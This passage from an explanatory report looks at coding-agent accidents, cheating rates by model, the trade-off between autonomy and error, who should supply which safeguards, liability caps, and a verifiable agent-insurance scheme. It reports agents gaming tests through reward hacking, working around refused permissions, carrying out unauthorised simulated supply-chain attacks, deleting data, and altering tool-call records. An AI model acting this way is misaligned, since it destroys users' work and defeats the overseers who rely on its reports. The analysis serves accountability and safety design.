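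*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Small differences mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance.

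Cheating and destructive error are different problems. An agent that rewrites a failing test so that it passes is cheating, but it destroys no data. An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong branch destroys work by mistake. The two problems can overlap, as in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, where an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

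*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified user reports. It labels 622 as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking, which means cheating on a task, such as by faking a test. These counts are uncertain because a model did the labelling and people may be more likely to report a lost file than a faked test. Still, a model's low reward hacking score is weak evidence that it rarely deletes the wrong thing.

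A model can also be better in one respect and worse in another. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting planted instructions, according to Faisal. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that cheated least, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two older OpenAI models. The testers had turned off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, so the result describes what the model attempts without them.

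Developers can also try to train a model to stop when it meets a restriction. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft intends the code to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), so nobody yet knows how well they will follow it.

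If the training works, it will make permissions more effective, because an agent whose command is refused will stop instead of searching for another token. It will help less when an agent breaks a rule without recognising it, for example by deleting a database it has misidentified as a test database.

### When errors fall and autonomy rises

If a better model makes a tenth as many mistakes per action and the team responds by letting agents take ten times as many unattended actions, the expected number of failures stays the same. The next table applies this to the developer from the earlier calculations.

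| Arrangement | Commands a year that could delete production data | Chance of a mistake per command | Expected harmful deletions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer works by hand | 2,500 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Agents do the work, with the same error rate | 25,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Agents use a model that errs a tenth as often | 25,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 |
| Agents use the original model, and only 2% of their commands can reach production | 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
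| Agents use the better model with the same narrow access | 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 |

With the better model, the developer gets ten times as much done for the same number of accidents. That may be worthwhile if the accidents are small, but each one may do more damage when nobody is watching. If an agent empties the online shop's orders table at midnight and staff notice at nine, the shop has failed to record nine hours of orders, or 540 at its usual rate. If somebody had noticed within ten minutes, as Crane did, the shop would have missed about ten orders before starting the repair.

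In this example, narrow access lowers the risk more than the better model does, and using both lowers it most. But the developer may trust the better model enough to restore full access. The expected number of deletions would then rise to 0.25 a year, five times as many as with the original model and a narrow token.

Improving the model is sometimes the better choice. If the workload is fixed, as with a clean-up job that runs once a night, a tenfold fall in the error rate means a tenfold fall in accidents. If use is growing, accidents still fall, though by less, as long as the error rate falls faster than use grows.

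Better models also help more than better controls where the agent needs the same permission that allows the harm. Faulty fixes were the largest remaining loss for the invented booking company, at $2,000 a year. A model that wrote half as many would save $1,000 a year, about twice the benefit of locking the backups. For a customer who cannot set up controls, the choice of model may be the main protection.

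Better models and better controls overlap, because some controls are models. Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study, could improve as models do, though it may miss the same dangers the agent misses.

### Who should supply each control?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to prevent the next one. With coding agents, the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply is different for each control.

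| Party | Controls it can supply cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training a model to ask when a target is unclear and stop when access is refused | Only the maker can change the training, and every user benefits |
| Tool maker | A sandbox that is on by default; separate development and production databases | The harness runs every command, whatever the user knows about security |
| Cloud provider | Narrow tokens, soft delete, and backups stored away from the data | The provider's system carries out the deletion |
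| Customer | Choosing the narrow token, keeping powerful ones away from the agent, and testing restores | Only the customer knows which data matters and what each task needs |

Suppose a cloud provider with 10,000 customers could build soft delete for $100,000, or $10 per customer. If each customer instead had to spend $500 on a substitute, the total would be $5 million, and the least experienced customers would probably go without. Replit similarly provided a safeguard itself when it separated its customers' databases automatically.

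Some controls depend on both the provider and the customer. A customer cannot choose a narrow token if the provider does not offer one, and offering one does little good if the easiest route through the website produces a broad token. At PocketOS, both Railway's form and Crane's handling of the token contributed to the loss. Amazon's explanation of the Kiro interruption as user error similarly leaves out Amazon's own part, because it made the agent and decided what permissions the agent received by default.

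The principle also helps in assessing Crane's demand that Railway require confirmation before a deletion. O'Reilly's commentator objected that APIs exist for automation, and that customers who want a person to confirm an action must build that step themselves. Compulsory confirmation would interrupt every legitimate script that deletes temporary storage, while soft delete gives much of the same protection and lets those scripts run. A provider could also let customers require confirmation only for the databases they select.

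Microsoft has begun to divide these duties in its own rules. Its revised internal standard has separate chapters for those who develop AI and those who deploy it, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Its *AI Code of Conduct*, which is separate from the draft for its models, requires customers to put strong technical controls on the decisions and actions of applications they build with its AI services. That requirement is reasonable for a software company with engineers, but a hairdresser who has asked an agent to build a booking page would find it harder to meet.

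### What contracts leave with the customer

Contracts often leave most of the loss with the customer, regardless of who could have prevented it. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the booking company paid $200 a month for its agents, the cap would be $2,400. Losing its production database would cost $20,000 with a working backup and $1 million without one.

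One argument for capping liability is that a model maker doesn't know whether its customer is working on a hobby site or the only copy of a company's records, so unlimited liability would force it to charge both kinds of customer for the more expensive risk. But under a low cap, the maker saves little money by preventing large accidents. Its reputation gives it another reason to prevent them, as Replit's chief executive showed by promising Lemkin a refund, but customers can't count on such goodwill.

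### Insurance for broken promises

In October 2026 Hua and colleagues proposed verifiable agent insurance, which would pay customers automatically when an agent broke a promise made by its supplier. It would work as follows:

1. The supplier writes a promise that a program can check, such as "the agent never uses a deletion tool without recorded approval". It sets a fixed payout and places a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money according to fixed rules.
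2. While the agent works, software in the harness records each tool call and each approval. It sends the user a signed code calculated from the record, so that anyone can detect a later change.
3. A user who finds a broken promise files a claim and puts down a smaller sum, which they lose if the claim fails.
4. The supplier has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, whose program checks it against the promise. If the record is missing or altered, the user wins.
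5. The smart contract pays the user or returns the money to the supplier's reserve.

Despite its name, the scheme works more like a security deposit than ordinary insurance, because the supplier puts up the money and no insurer spreads the risk. It would give suppliers a direct reason to improve their agents. With a $1,000 payout and one broken promise in every 10,000 sessions, a supplier would pay an average of ten cents a session, and halving the failure rate would save five cents a session.

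The protected record matters because the agent or its supplier might change an ordinary one. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face attack that found agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The scheme still assumes that the agent cannot modify the recording harness.

The researchers tested the checks on three benchmarks and detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When they changed two of the benchmarks to record approvals and other details in a fixed format, the share rose to 79.8%. The checks wrongly reported a violation in about 7% of clean runs.

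Those averages make the checks look better than they are, because 427 of the 709 runs with violations came from a benchmark of planted instructions, where the checks caught 93%. On the other two benchmarks, which covered customer service and office work, the checks caught 18% at first and 59% after the change.

Coding agents would be harder to insure. They do much of their work through a shell, which accepts almost any command, and the record includes each command but not all of its effects. In July 2026 a user reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted the contents of their home folder because it got the folder's path wrong. The insurance program could check whether the user had approved that exact command, but not which files it would delete.

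A promise to cover only damage from commands the user didn't approve could also leave the user with the loss. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, and under such a promise they would have had no claim for damage from those they approved.

The size of the reserve is another problem. In Hua and colleagues' example, it covers ten payouts. A faulty update could make an agent break the same promise for thousands of customers in one day, and everyone after the first ten would have to wait for somebody to add money. Hua and colleagues have not worked out how large the payouts and reserves should be. They also warn that a supplier could deliberately trigger violations in its own sessions and claim the reserve before its customers do.
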